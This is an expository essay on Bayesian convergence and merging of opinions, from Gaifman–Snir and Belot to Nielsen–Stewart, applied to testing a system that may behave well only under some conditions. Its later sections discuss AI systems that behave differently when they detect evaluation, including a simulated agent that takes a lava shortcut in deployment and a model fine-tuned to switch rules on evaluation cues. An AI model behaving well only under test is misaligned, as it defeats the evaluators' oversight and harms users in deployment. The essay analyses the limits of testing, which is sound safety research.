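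Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, points out that an observer's probability for a claim converges even when the observations do not determine whether the claim is true, but the limit need not be 0 or 1. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot gives the example of an observer who hears only the results of a coin's tosses. The observer can learn whether the coin favors heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Two observers who start with different opinions about the denomination will keep them, and both can predict this before the first toss.

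### Almost surely, according to whom?

For claims harder than the universal one, the qualification "in almost every world" matters. There may be worlds in which an observer never converges to the truth, and the theorem guarantees only that the observer's own prior gives the set of such worlds probability zero. In part (II), the two observers agree about which sets of worlds have probability zero because their priors are compatible, but neither has any assurance independent of those priors that the actual world is not in one of these sets.

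Gaifman and Snir described their theorem as an "inner justification" and denied that it justified any particular prior. They compared it to the law of large numbers. Someone who believes a coin is fair can infer from that law that the share of heads will almost certainly approach one half, but the inference gives no reason to think the coin is fair.

Some Bayesians, including Savage, had used the convergence theorems to answer the complaint that their account of reasoning is too subjective. Two philosophers of science, Clark Glymour in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) and John Earman in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), objected that the theorems establish only that an observer *expects* to reach the truth, not that the observer will reach it. Nobody in the later debate disputes this, and the argument is now about whether the expectation is itself a fault.

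Belot thinks it is. His argument needs a claim that no finite record could prove or refute, such as "The system misbehaves on only finitely many inputs." Whatever the record so far, the system could behave perfectly from now on, or it could keep failing from time to time forever.

Suppose that an observer watches the results one at a time and gives this claim a probability at each stage. After some finite record, the probability might stay on the same side of one half whatever results follow. The observer will then be wrong in some world, because that record left open whether the claim was true. Otherwise, every record has continuations that take the probability above one half and others that take it below. Belot calls such an observer *open-minded*. An adversary could choose the results so that this observer wavers forever, using a long run of passes to push the probability up, then a stretch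 with regular failures to push it down, and so on.

So whatever the prior, the observer fails to settle on the right answer in some worlds. Belot proves the stronger result that any finite record has a continuation on which the observer fails. Yet by the convergence theorem, the observer must give the set of all such worlds probability zero.

Belot then argues that these failures are typical for open-minded observers. He uses "typical" in a sense from topology, which studies closeness and limits without using distances or probabilities. He explains it with a game in which two players take turns extending the record by a finite block of results, forever. The first player wants the finished sequence to belong to a certain set, and the second wants to keep it out. If the second player can always succeed, whatever the first one does, topologists call the set *meagre* and treat it as negligibly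 small. The sequences on which an open-minded observer eventually stops wavering form a meagre set, because the second player can add, at every turn, a block that takes the observer's probability above one half followed by a block that takes it below. In this topological sense, the observer wavers forever on almost every sequence.

Belot concludes that Bayesian reasoning makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". An observer may pick the prior that seems best suited to a problem and still think there is some chance of never reaching the truth. On the standard theory, that combination is incoherent. The theory also requires the observer to be as certain of eventual success on this problem as on the easy one of estimating a coin's bias. Belot considers the reply that the sequences on which an observer fails are only far-fetched skeptical scenarios, like a deceiving demon. He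 rejects this because observation eventually rules out every false sequence.

Belot's argument does not apply to the claim that the system behaves well on every input, since a single failure would refute that claim. If the tests run through all the inputs, then by the two-line calculation the observer converges to the truth in every world, typical or not. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of problems for which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, and proves that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which it is not. Belot's argument would therefore matter for Ann and Ben if they disagreed about subtler claims, such as whether the system's failures will ever stop.

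### Replies to Belot

Several of the replies reject the use of topology. Huttegger (2015) argues that topology and probability are separate theories with different subjects, and that an observer need not give a topologically large set a positive probability. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, 2018) goes further and calls the topological standard self-defeating, arguing that it requires extreme opinions in advance about matters such as the long-run frequency of a result.

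In the game, the second player can add enough passes to bring the pass rate above 99 percent, then enough failures to bring it below 1 percent, and can do this again on every turn. So in a topologically typical sequence the pass rate never settles. An observer who gave typical sequences probability 1 would have to be certain, before running a single test, that the system has no long-run pass rate, which is not a modest opinion. Cisewski and colleagues propose another standard of modesty, based on consensus. They hold that people with rival scientific opinions should respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes, and by that standard merging is a sign of modesty.

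Nielsen and Stewart answered Cisewski and colleagues in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), arguing that Belot does not endorse the strong conditions they attribute to him. Belot's text supports this reading. He complains that Bayesians are *forbidden* to think that they might fail in the long run, and one can object to that without holding that everyone ought to expect failure. The argument about pass rates defeats a requirement to follow topology, but it is much weaker against the request that Bayesians be allowed a little doubt.

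Huttegger also questions how open-minded Belot's observers are. No prior can be open-minded about every set of sequences, so being open-minded about one question means being closed-minded about others, which is sometimes reasonable. He gives the example of an observer who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is rational and who gives every rational number from 0 to 1 a positive probability. At first, the observer thinks the tosses might end in an unbroken run of heads or of tails, because the chance of heads could be 1 or 0. Seeing one head and one tail rules out both values, so the observer becomes certain that the tosses will not end in such a run. Huttegger sees nothing wrong with this, even though no finite record can logically settle the question.

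Huttegger's main reply in 2015 was that real observers never see an infinite sequence. Any finite set of results fits some sequences on which observers would succeed and others on which they would fail. He therefore adopted an approach that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1948, which takes events as basic instead of complete infinite sequences. It treats two events as the same if the difference between them has probability zero. Failure has probability zero, so it counts as the impossible event, and convergence holds without exceptions. Huttegger conceded that this could look like sweeping the failures "deeper under the carpet", but he thought it principled, because the approach discards only distinctions that no one could detect from finitely many observations.

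By 2022 Huttegger wanted a different approach. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* describes the earlier one as explaining the worry away, and grants that there is something troubling about applying the convergence theorem to certain infinite claims, whatever one thinks of the topology. Its proposal uses *nonstandard* numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities that obey many of the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Huttegger replaces the endless series of coin tosses with one that has an infinitely large number of tosses, including a last toss. An observer who thinks the coin is fair assigns probability one half to the claim "the last toss lands heads" after every finite number of tosses, and so expects no finite inquiry to get closer to the truth. But the same observer may reasonably expect finite inquiry to get ever closer to the truth about the long-run share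 of heads.

Huttegger proves that an observer expects a probability to approach the truth in this sense exactly when the observer thinks that evidence from infinitely remote stages would add nothing significant. This allows modesty without requiring it, and the original theorem remains correct. He notes that the same treatment works for merging. His result doesn't answer Glymour and Earman's point, and he doesn't claim that it does. An observer's judgment about whether remote evidence would add anything significant depends on their prior, and two observers can differ over it.

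### Giving up the rule for "all"

Adam Elga replied to Belot in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) by rejecting the convergence theorems' assumption that probability is *countably additive*. This means that for any infinite sequence of events, at most one of which can happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the Bayesian approach, thought that rationality required this only for finitely many events. Elga proved that an observer whose probabilities are only finitely additive can have the humility Belot asked for, doubting that their opinions will converge or even being certain that they won't.

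Gaifman and Snir's rule for "for all" is a form of countable additivity, so this reply affects the simplest case too. Suppose an observer gives the universal claim a probability of 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to a first failure somewhere on the list, but the observer gives each particular position a probability of zero. Countable additivity rules this out, because infinitely many zeros cannot add up to 0.4, but finite additivity allows it. The observer is certain the first n inputs will pass, whatever n is, and yet thinks there is a 40 percent chance that some input will fail. Passed tests therefore never raise the observer's probability for the universal claim. It is still 0.6 after a million of them, and it stays there after every further test, even if every input on the list passes.

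If the two numbers were 0.01 and 0.99, the observer would remain 99 percent confident of a failure that never comes. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) raises a similar objection to Elga's humble priors and to similar ones from Nielsen and Stewart, who had extended Elga's reply. It argues that these priors allow an observer's probabilities to be *deceptive*, meaning that they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis as evidence accumulates. On this view, a prior that can lead to such certainty is not modest, even if its holder admitted from the start that something might go wrong.

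The choice between finite and countable additivity remains open. *Beyond Finite Additivity* notes that the strong theorems about convergence of opinion rely on countable additivity, weighs this against de Finetti's case for doing without it, and doesn't settle whether to adopt it. Most working statisticians routinely assume it. If Ann and Ben do too, they can rely on the two-line calculation, but if either does not, they might still disagree after testing every possible input.

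## Priors that rule out what others think possible

Two observers' priors can violate absolute continuity without either observer seeming dogmatic. Suppose Cara and Dan watch a system take an endless series of tests. They agree that it passes each test independently at a fixed but unknown rate. Cara thinks every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Dan gives probability 0.1 to the system passing every test and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the same range.

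Cara's prior gives n passes in a row a probability of 1 / (n + 1). This falls toward zero as n grows, so by the rule for "for all" she must give probability zero to the claim that every test passes. She excludes this claim unintentionally, because she spreads her probability evenly over infinitely many pass rates, which leaves none for any single rate, including a rate of exactly 1.

Since a probability of zero stays at zero, Cara's and Dan's probabilities develop like this as long as the system keeps passing:

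| Passes in a row | Cara: every test passes | Dan: every test passes | Cara: next test passes | Dan: next test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.909 | 0.957 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 900 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.9989 | 0.99999 |

After 90 passes, Dan's probability for the universal claim is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/91) = 0.91, and Cara's is still 0. Yet both are nearly certain that the next test will pass.

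They disagree about longer runs. After the 90 passes, Dan gives a probability of 0.92 to another 1,000 consecutive passes, and Cara gives it 0.08. If those passes come, Cara's probability for a further 1,000 rises to 0.52, but her probability for a further 10,000 is only about 0.10. However many passes they see, there is always some longer run over which she expects a failure and Dan does not. This would matter a great deal for a system that will handle millions of requests.

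After a single failure, Dan would drop the universal claim. The rest of his prior is the same as Cara's, so they would agree about everything from then on.

### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Nielsen and Stewart proved a general result about such cases, which they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. It uses a theorem of the French mathematician Henri Lebesgue, by which we can split any prior Q into two parts by comparing it with another prior P:

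Q = δ Qa + (1 − δ) Qs

Here Qa is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Qs is *singular* with respect to P, meaning that some event has probability 1 under Qs and probability 0 under P. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1, and Nielsen and Stewart call it the degree to which Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. For Dan, δ is 0.9 because the part of his prior that he spreads evenly is identical to Cara's prior, and he puts the remaining 0.1 on a claim to which Cara gives probability 0.

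Suppose two observers, with priors P and Q, learn the same growing record, which eventually settles every event in question. Suppose also that P gives positive probability to every finite record that has positive probability under Q. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P to degree δ, then under Q the total variation distance between the observers' posteriors goes to 0 with probability δ and to 1 with probability 1 − δ.

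Before any tests, Dan thinks there is a 0.9 chance that his and Cara's opinions will merge and a 0.1 chance that they will end up as far apart as two observers' opinions can be. Cara is certain that they will merge, because Dan has ruled out nothing that she thinks possible. The distance between their opinions always equals Dan's current probability for the universal claim, so it starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.91 after 90 passes.

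The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the case where δ is 1. In the earlier coin example, only the first observer rules out chances of heads above ½. The second observer's prior has degree ½ with respect to the first's, so the second observer assigns probability ½ to their opinions not merging.

To prove the law, we can imagine that a biased coin toss decides which part of Dan's prior describes the system. With probability 0.9 it is the evenly spread part, which is absolutely continuous with respect to Cara's prior, so the two merge by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. With probability 0.1 it is the singular part, under which some event, here "every test passes", has probability 1, though it has probability 0 under Cara's prior. No finite record that both consider possible can change a probability of 0 or 1, so the distance between the singular part and Cara's prior stays at 1.

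Dan doesn't know which part of his prior is right, but by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem again, his opinion merges with whichever part is. The theorem applies because each part is absolutely continuous with respect to his whole prior, since any event with probability zero under the whole also has probability zero under each part. In the example, his probability for the universal claim climbs toward 1 if every test passes and drops to 0 at the first failure, so his distance from Cara goes to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second.

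Under the law, Dan cannot coherently think that the distance might settle at an intermediate value such as 0.6, or swing back and forth forever. Ann and Ben's disagreement about whether their system is sound does settle at an intermediate value, about 0.80, but this is possible only because their tests never determine whether it is sound.

The law also yields a converse to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which Kalai and Lehrer had proved in a less general form. If Dan were certain that he would merge with Cara, δ would have to be 1, so his prior would be absolutely continuous with respect to hers. Absolute continuity is therefore necessary for observers who share evidence to be certain of merging. In *Merging and Testing Opinions* (2014), Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni showed that it remains necessary when probabilities are only finitely additive, provided that P rules out no finite record.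 But it is no longer sufficient under finite additivity, and they give an example of observers who satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree persistently.

At the opposite extreme, δ is 0. In QuantEcon's example, one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, and another is certain that it does so 75 percent of the time. Neither learns anything from the tosses, so their forecasts of the next toss always differ by 0.45. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 from the start.

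### A grain of truth

An observer can avoid Cara's difficulty by giving some probability, however small, to the process that actually generates the results. Kalai and Lehrer call this a "grain of truth" in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They show that if two players in an endlessly repeated game each give positive probability to the strategy the other has chosen, they eventually predict each other's moves accurately and settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

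A grain of truth in the prior is enough for merging. Suppose an observer gives the true process T a weight w > 0, so that the prior is P = wT + (1 − w)R, where R stands for everything else the observer considers. Because w is positive, any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under T. T is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to P, and by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the observer's forecasts merge with the truth. A smaller w can delay merging but cannot prevent it.

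Two observers who each have a grain of truth will merge with the truth, and therefore with each other, even if each rules out much of what the other considers possible. Suppose one observer is sure a system fails either 1 or 2 percent of its tests, another is sure it fails either 1 or 10 percent, and each thinks their own two options equally likely. If the true rate is 1 percent, they will merge, although beforehand each would have put the chance of merging at only one half.

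If the true rate is 2 percent, only one of them has a grain of truth. The other will become certain of 1 percent, which is the closer of the two remaining options in Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.004 per test, against 0.051 for 10 percent), and will keep forecasting half the true number of failures. QuantEcon describes the same pattern in an observer who believes that all the data come from one of two distributions, when they really come from a mixture of both. This observer settles on the closer distribution and keeps making wrong forecasts.

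Cara's prior has no grain of truth, whatever the true pass rate is, because it gives every exact rate probability zero. Her forecasts of the next test still converge to the true rate, because she gives positive probability to every interval around it, however narrow, and her probability concentrates near the true rate as results come in.

If the system passes every test, the divergences between the true forecasts and Cara's add up to ln(n + 1) after n tests, which is 4.5 after 90 tests and 13.8 after a million. Her error on each new test shrinks toward zero, so she gets better at predicting the next result. But the total grows without limit, so she never merges with the truth over the whole future. Dan gave the truth a weight of 0.1, so his total never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3.

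Lehrer and Smorodinsky found many other cases where forecasts of the near future come together at almost all times, even without absolute continuity. This happens whenever an observer's prior is diffused around the truth.

### Is the condition reasonable to demand?

Absolute continuity is a weak assumption when the number of tests is fixed. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that in a game with finitely many rounds it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule to what they see. In a game with infinitely many rounds it is a stronger assumption, because it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time.

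Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, suspect that economists accepted the condition because it is so plausible in the finite case. Consider an observer who gives equal probability to every possible record of 20 tests. There are about a million such records, and the observer has ruled out none of them. If the tests never end, an observer who treats all records of each length as equally likely is in effect certain that every test is a fair coin toss. This observer is sure that the long-run pass rate will be exactly 50 percent, and would not expect anything else even after a thousand passes in a row. The same rule that looks open-minded over 20 tests is, in Miller and Sanchirico's word, "opinionated" over infinitely many. (Cara's prior is uniform over pass rates, not over records, which is why she can learn.)

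They also gave a new proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, using bets to show how much the condition assumes. Suppose one observer is certain that a system passes each test with probability 0.99, and another is certain that the probability is 0.95. The less confident observer agrees to pay the other $1.50 for every pass and to receive $48.50 for every failure. Each expects to gain $1 per test and, by the law of large numbers, is certain of winning an average of $1 per test in the long run. They cannot both win, so each is certain of an outcome that the other considers impossible.

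Miller and Sanchirico extended this to any two priors. The observers bet on an event whenever finitely many tests will settle it and their probabilities for it differ by more than some fixed amount. Once that bet is settled, they look for the next such disagreement. If they keep disagreeing forever, they make infinitely many bets and contradict each other about which long-run averages are possible. Lasting disagreement therefore always violates absolute continuity.

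On this basis Miller and Sanchirico argue that the condition has no behavioral meaning apart from convergence, so assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. They picture a prior as a tree, with a branch for each possible result and a probability for the next result at every fork. Bayes' rule only converts between these probabilities and the probabilities of whole sequences, so it gives no reason to expect two observers' trees to have similar probabilities far from the root. A sequel, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), proved that two priors drawn at random, under a very broad definition of a random draw, are almost surely singular and have no chance of merging even weakly.

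The relevance of this result depends on whether real priors resemble random ones. In the informal version from 1996, chance sets the probability at each fork separately, so an observer with such a prior would have no more reason to expect a pass after a thousand passes than after a thousand failures. People who run tests don't think this way. Miller and Sanchirico allow for this in a note, where they accept absolute continuity as reasonable for observers who all assume independent results governed by a finite number of unknown parameters. But absolute continuity can fail even for such observers. Cara and Dan both assume independent results with one unknown rate, and they violate the condition because Dan singles out one value of that rate.

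Miller and Sanchirico object to the grain of truth on similar grounds. There are uncountably many possible processes, and an observer can give positive probability to only countably many. To be sure of having a grain of truth, an observer would need to know a great deal before seeing the first result. One answer is to consider every process that a computer program could simulate. There are only countably many programs, so each can have positive probability. If two observers give positive probability to all of these processes and none to any others, their priors are mutually absolutely continuous, whatever the weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* does something similar for games, constructing a large class of strategies that allows agents of the same kind to have a grain of truth about one another. But no computer can calculate a prior over all programs exactly, and probably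 no human observer's opinions come close to one.

Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. They ask which other priors an observer's prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to. It cannot be all of them, because over infinite sequences no single prior rules out as little as that would require. Nor can philosophers require observers to give every possibility a positive probability, since in a large enough space every prior must give some possibility probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart also doubt that the condition describes real people, because it "just assumes a great deal of agreement out of the gate". Huttegger and colleagues likewise present absolute continuity as the leading example of how two observers can agree before making any observations.

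Earman suggested in *Bayes or Bust?* that shared zeros might be a normal part of science. On this view, decisions about which hypotheses get probability zero help to define a scientific community, and an account of scientific inference has to be relative to a community. Cara and Dan would then belong to different communities. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this nearly begs the question. If people count as a community only when they share their zeros, then communities share zeros by definition, and we learn nothing about whether people who actually work together do. This is a good reply to a claim about how scientists behave, but it doesn't answer Earman's other point, that inference is relative to what a group has agreed to take seriously. The converse theorem supports that point, since observers can be certain of merging only if they already agree on their zeros.

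Nielsen and Stewart also deny that failures of absolute continuity identify the radical disagreements. Two observers violate the condition if one gives an event probability 0.000001 and the other gives it zero, but they need not violate it if one gives the event 0.99 and the other 0.01. The small probability matters only over a very long record. If Dan had given the universal claim one chance in a million instead of one in ten, he would have needed about a million passes before thinking it more likely than not. Until the record was nearly that long, his opinions and Cara's would have been hard to tell apart.

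Nielsen and Stewart's question has a partial answer when observers know each other's priors. Cara could move 1 percent of her probability to Dan's prior, and she would then rule out nothing that Dan thinks possible. She would lose little, because her new prior gives every record at least 0.99 times the probability that her old one did. Her probability for the universal claim would start at 0.001 and reach one half after 998 passes.

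Cara could decline to do this and still be coherent, so Nielsen and Stewart are right that Bayesian rationality doesn't demand it. But she has a good reason to do it if she wants evidence to be able to settle the dispute, which is the standard of modesty that Cisewski and colleagues proposed. Nielsen and Stewart object that this standard doesn't specify which priors it covers or how much evidence it allows. The 1 percent remedy has the same limitation, because it covers only opinions Cara has heard of.

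### If Ann ruled out the conditional hypothesis

Ann and Ben satisfy the condition but still disagree. If Ann instead thought a conditional system impossible and moved its 0.08 to the sound hypothesis, she would assign 0.80 to sound and 0.20 to faulty. After 1,000 passes, she would be practically certain that the system is sound. The test results would not reveal the problem, because both she and Ben would expect the system to pass the next test.

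Now suppose that the company puts the system to work and it makes an unauthorized transfer, and that faulty systems misbehave on 5 percent of inputs in use, as they do in tests. A sound system would never make such a transfer, so Ann has only the faulty hypothesis left. She must conclude that the system passed 1,000 tests by luck, though the chance of that was about 5 in 10²³. She must also expect the system to fail each further test with probability 0.05, however many it passes. Ben, who thought a conditional system possible all along, would conclude that the system is conditional and expect it to keep passing tests.

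In practice, Ann would probably admit that she had overlooked a possibility and start again with a new prior. The philosopher Isaac Levi's theory of inquiry permits such changes in some circumstances, even without new evidence. Nielsen and Stewart think that this freedom makes agreement harder to guarantee, because people can use it in different ways. In Ann's case it would help, since no amount of evidence could otherwise bring her to Ben's hypothesis. She would still have to choose a probability for that hypothesis, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

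## Hypotheses that agree on every tested input

In the original example, neither Ann nor Ben rules anything out, but they go on disagreeing because passing a test doesn't favor either hypothesis. Sound and conditional systems both pass a given test with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so a pass leaves them unchanged. After any number of passes, Ann is still at 9 to 1 in favor of sound over conditional, and Ben is still at 1 to 9.

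Hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when they give every possible test result the same probability. This can happen even if the system sometimes fails. Suppose two hypotheses both imply that the system fails 2 percent of its tests, at random, and differ only about what it does on untested inputs. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 and a pass has one of 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, so no combination of results changes the odds between the hypotheses.

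As long as the system keeps passing, an observer's probability for "sound" splits into two factors:

P(sound | record) = P(sound or conditional | record) × P(sound | sound or conditional)

The first factor is the observer's confidence that the system is not faulty, and it rises toward 1 with every pass. The second is the share of that confidence assigned to "sound". It is 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben, and it depends only on their priors.

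### Ann and Ben after 100 passes

| Passes in a row | Ann: sound | Ann: conditional | Ann: faulty | Ben: sound | Ben: conditional | Ben: faulty | Gap on "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.802 | 0.089 | 0.109 | 0.067 | 0.605 | 0.328 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.895 | 0.006 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.80 |

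Their forecasts for the next test start at 0.990 and 0.975 and end at 0.9999 and 0.9997, so they nearly agree about test results. But they disagree more than they did at the start about whether the system is sound, which someone who asked them only about test results would miss.

The tests could detect only the faulty hypothesis, and 100 passes all but eliminated it. The probability it lost went to "sound" and "conditional", in the ratio 9 to 1 for Ann and 1 to 9 for Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors", and this is how Ben's probability for "sound" doubled. But his probability for "conditional" doubled too, because the faulty hypothesis was a competitor of both.

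Ann and Ben agree on how probable a pass is under each of the three hypotheses, but not on how probable it is if the system is not sound. "Not sound" combines the conditional and faulty hypotheses, and each observer weights them differently. Ann thinks an unsound system is probably faulty, so she would have expected it to fail within 100 tests. For her, the 100 passes have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 in favor of "sound" over "not sound". Ben thinks an unsound system is nearly as likely to be conditional as faulty, so his ratio is only about 2.1. The same record is therefore stronger evidence of soundness for Ann, who already thought soundness more probable than Ben did.

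Nielsen and Stewart distinguish two ways in which shared evidence can move two people's opinions further apart. It polarizes them *with respect to an event* if the person who thought the event less likely lowers their probability for it and the other person raises theirs. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the first person and above 1 for the second. Ann's and Ben's ratios are both above 1, so both become more confident that the system is sound, Ann by more. The record does polarize them *globally*, meaning that it increases the total variation distance between their opinions. That distance rises from 0.67 to 0.80 over everything they have opinions about, including which hypothesis is true, but falls from 0.30 to 0.004 over test results alone.

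### Where opinions settle in general

An observer's probability for any claim A tends to a limit as results come in:

P(A | first n results) → P(A | the complete record)

The complete record consists of every result the tests would produce if they went on forever. The limit exists and has this value except on a set of records to which the observer gives probability zero. This follows from the theorem of Doob's that Gaifman and Snir used to prove convergence to the truth. Their separating tests also made the right-hand side equal to 1 or 0. Without separating tests, it can be any number in between.

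The limit of Ann's probability for "sound" is 0.9 if the system never fails and 0 if it ever does. She gives those outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the limit is 0.72 on average, the same as her prior. Ben's possible limits are 0.1 and 0, which he thinks equally likely, so his average is 0.05. Both can work this out before the first test, so they know in advance that no record of tests will take Ann above 0.9 or Ben above 0.1.

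The probability of some claims does converge to 1 or 0 as tests accumulate, whatever the results, except in cases that have probability zero. Gaifman and Snir characterize these as the claims that can be built from test results using "and", "or" and "not" in countably many steps. Examples are "the system fails at most three tests" and "its failure rate tends to 5 percent". "The system is sound" is not such a claim for either Ann or Ben.

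The phrase "exceptions of probability zero" makes this class depend on the observer. If Ann ruled out the conditional hypothesis, "sound" and "never fails a test" would differ only in cases to which she gives probability zero. She would then think the tests settle whether the system is sound, while Ben would think they do not. So two observers can disagree about what the tests can show as well as about what the system is like, and the test results cannot resolve either disagreement.

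### The assumption that fails

This is consistent with the merging theorems. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers events that the growing record eventually settles. Nielsen and Stewart make this explicit by assuming that the evidence is *complete*, meaning that it eventually settles every event to which the observers assign probabilities. If we include only test results, Ann and Ben's evidence is complete, and their opinions merge, as the theorem implies. If we add the event that the system is sound, the evidence is no longer complete and the theorem does not apply.

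Absolute continuity and completeness can each fail while the other holds. Nielsen and Stewart's Consensus-or-Polarization Law keeps completeness and relaxes absolute continuity. In Ann and Ben's case, absolute continuity holds but completeness fails, so their distance can settle at 0.80.

In the Gaifman–Snir framework, the separation condition fails because a world with a sound system and a world with one that behaves well only under some conditions can produce the same test record.

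Adding a background assumption, such as "the system behaves elsewhere as it does on tested inputs", would help only observers who were already certain of it. They could conclude that a system that passes every test is sound. Gaifman and Snir state a theorem that guarantees convergence in almost every world where some background claim is true, even if observers do not converge in other worlds. But the theorem requires that the tests settle the background claim as well. The tests do settle "the system fails some test", and in worlds where that is true, Ann and Ben come to agree that the system is faulty. The tests do not settle whether the system behaves elsewhere as it does on tested inputs, because a sound system and a conditional one differ only on untested inputs.

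### Systems that can pick up on a test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved a version of this result for evaluations of AI systems and named the problem "normative indistinguishability". An evaluator observes *histories*, which are sequences of inputs and the system's responses. A hypothesis about the system's alignment determines the system's *policy*, the probability of each response given the history so far and a signal. The signal is anything available to the system that is correlated with whether it is being evaluated, such as the formatting of the prompts or the mix of questions. Santos-Grueiro calls a system *evaluation-aware* if its behavior depends on such a signal. A statistical dependence on formatting is enough, even if the system has no concept of a test.

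His theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of histories, and that some hypotheses under consideration allow behavior to depend on the signal. It also assumes that two hypotheses have policies that agree on every history the evaluator can observe but differ on others. It concludes that no behavioral test of this kind can distinguish those two hypotheses.

The proof writes the probability of a history as a product. Each step contributes the probability that the evaluator sends a certain input and the probability that the system gives a certain response. The product is then averaged over the values that the signal can take during an evaluation. The evaluator's probabilities do not depend on which hypothesis is true, and the system's are the same on both hypotheses by assumption. So every history has the same probability on both, and so does every data set made up of histories.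 A rule that decides between the two hypotheses from the data alone can do no better than chance. (Ann may still do better than chance, if her prior happens to be a good one.)

The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two hypotheses agree on every tested input. The proof does not need the evaluation to be finite, and an evaluator who repeated the same histories forever still could not tell the two apart. Finite testing and flexible policies matter because they make it likely that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, and adds that tests might in principle identify the system's policy if it could only be of a very restricted kind, such as one without memory.

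The signal, which the example of Ann and Ben leaves out, prevents testers from closing the gap even by trying every input that the system will ever meet. If the system can detect a cue that is present whenever anyone runs a test, its response to an input in a test does not show how it would respond to the same input in ordinary use. In Gaifman and Snir's terms, the list of occasions has two entries for that input, and testers can check only one of them.

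Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent must cross a grid containing lava. The safe bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the deployment layouts. One simulated agent always avoids the lava. Another keeps to the bridge when there are many guardrails and takes a shortcut when there are few. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to follow one rule when a message announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. On new prompts, the model always followed the right rule as long as the messages kept their original wording.

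He also derives a limit on how far behavior in tests and in use can diverge. It relies on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. Let I be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is under evaluation or in use, taking the two settings as equally likely. The system can only respond to the setting through its observations, so its actions cannot carry more information about the setting than its observations do. It follows that

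total variation distance between its actions in the two settings ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the system can tell tests from use only by a cue that is right 60 percent of the time. Then I is about 0.020 and the bound is about 0.20, so any behavior can be at most 20 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. If the cue is right only 51 percent of the time, the bound falls to 0.02. Evaluators can therefore limit how much a system's behavior differs between tests and use by making tests resemble ordinary use, though a difference of 2 percentage points over a million requests is still 20,000 requests.

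The formula also does not show that a system that misbehaved whenever the 60 percent cue pointed to "use" would misbehave in 40 percent of its tests, because the cue is wrong that often. To match a sound system on every test, it must misbehave only in circumstances that never arise in testing. Santos-Grueiro's claim that any nonzero amount of information is enough to create a nontrivial set of indistinguishable hypotheses is too strong if every cue that appears in use also sometimes appears in tests, because testing would then distinguish the hypotheses eventually, if slowly. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes this related case, in which the inputs that trigger unsafe behavior are rare in testing and common in use.

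Santos-Grueiro calls behavioral tests indispensable for assessing capability and filtering out clearly incompetent systems, and he denies that passing them is a sign of deception. He thinks the mistake is extrapolating from results within the tested range to claims about the system in general. The example also shows how useful tests can be, since 100 of them lowered Ben's probability that the system was faulty from 0.50 to 0.006.

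### One counterexample would be enough

Ann could challenge Ben to produce a single input on which the system misbehaves. One exception refutes a universal claim, and writers on AI safety often define the property as universal. For instance, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, counts a system as unsafe if it commits one violation on any input. An unauthorized transfer from a company's account would reduce both Ann's and Ben's probabilities for "sound" to zero, whatever their priors, so their dispute is over a fact that someone could discover.

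However, the search can settle the disagreement only if Ben is right and somebody finds the exception. If nobody finds one, Ann may be right, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

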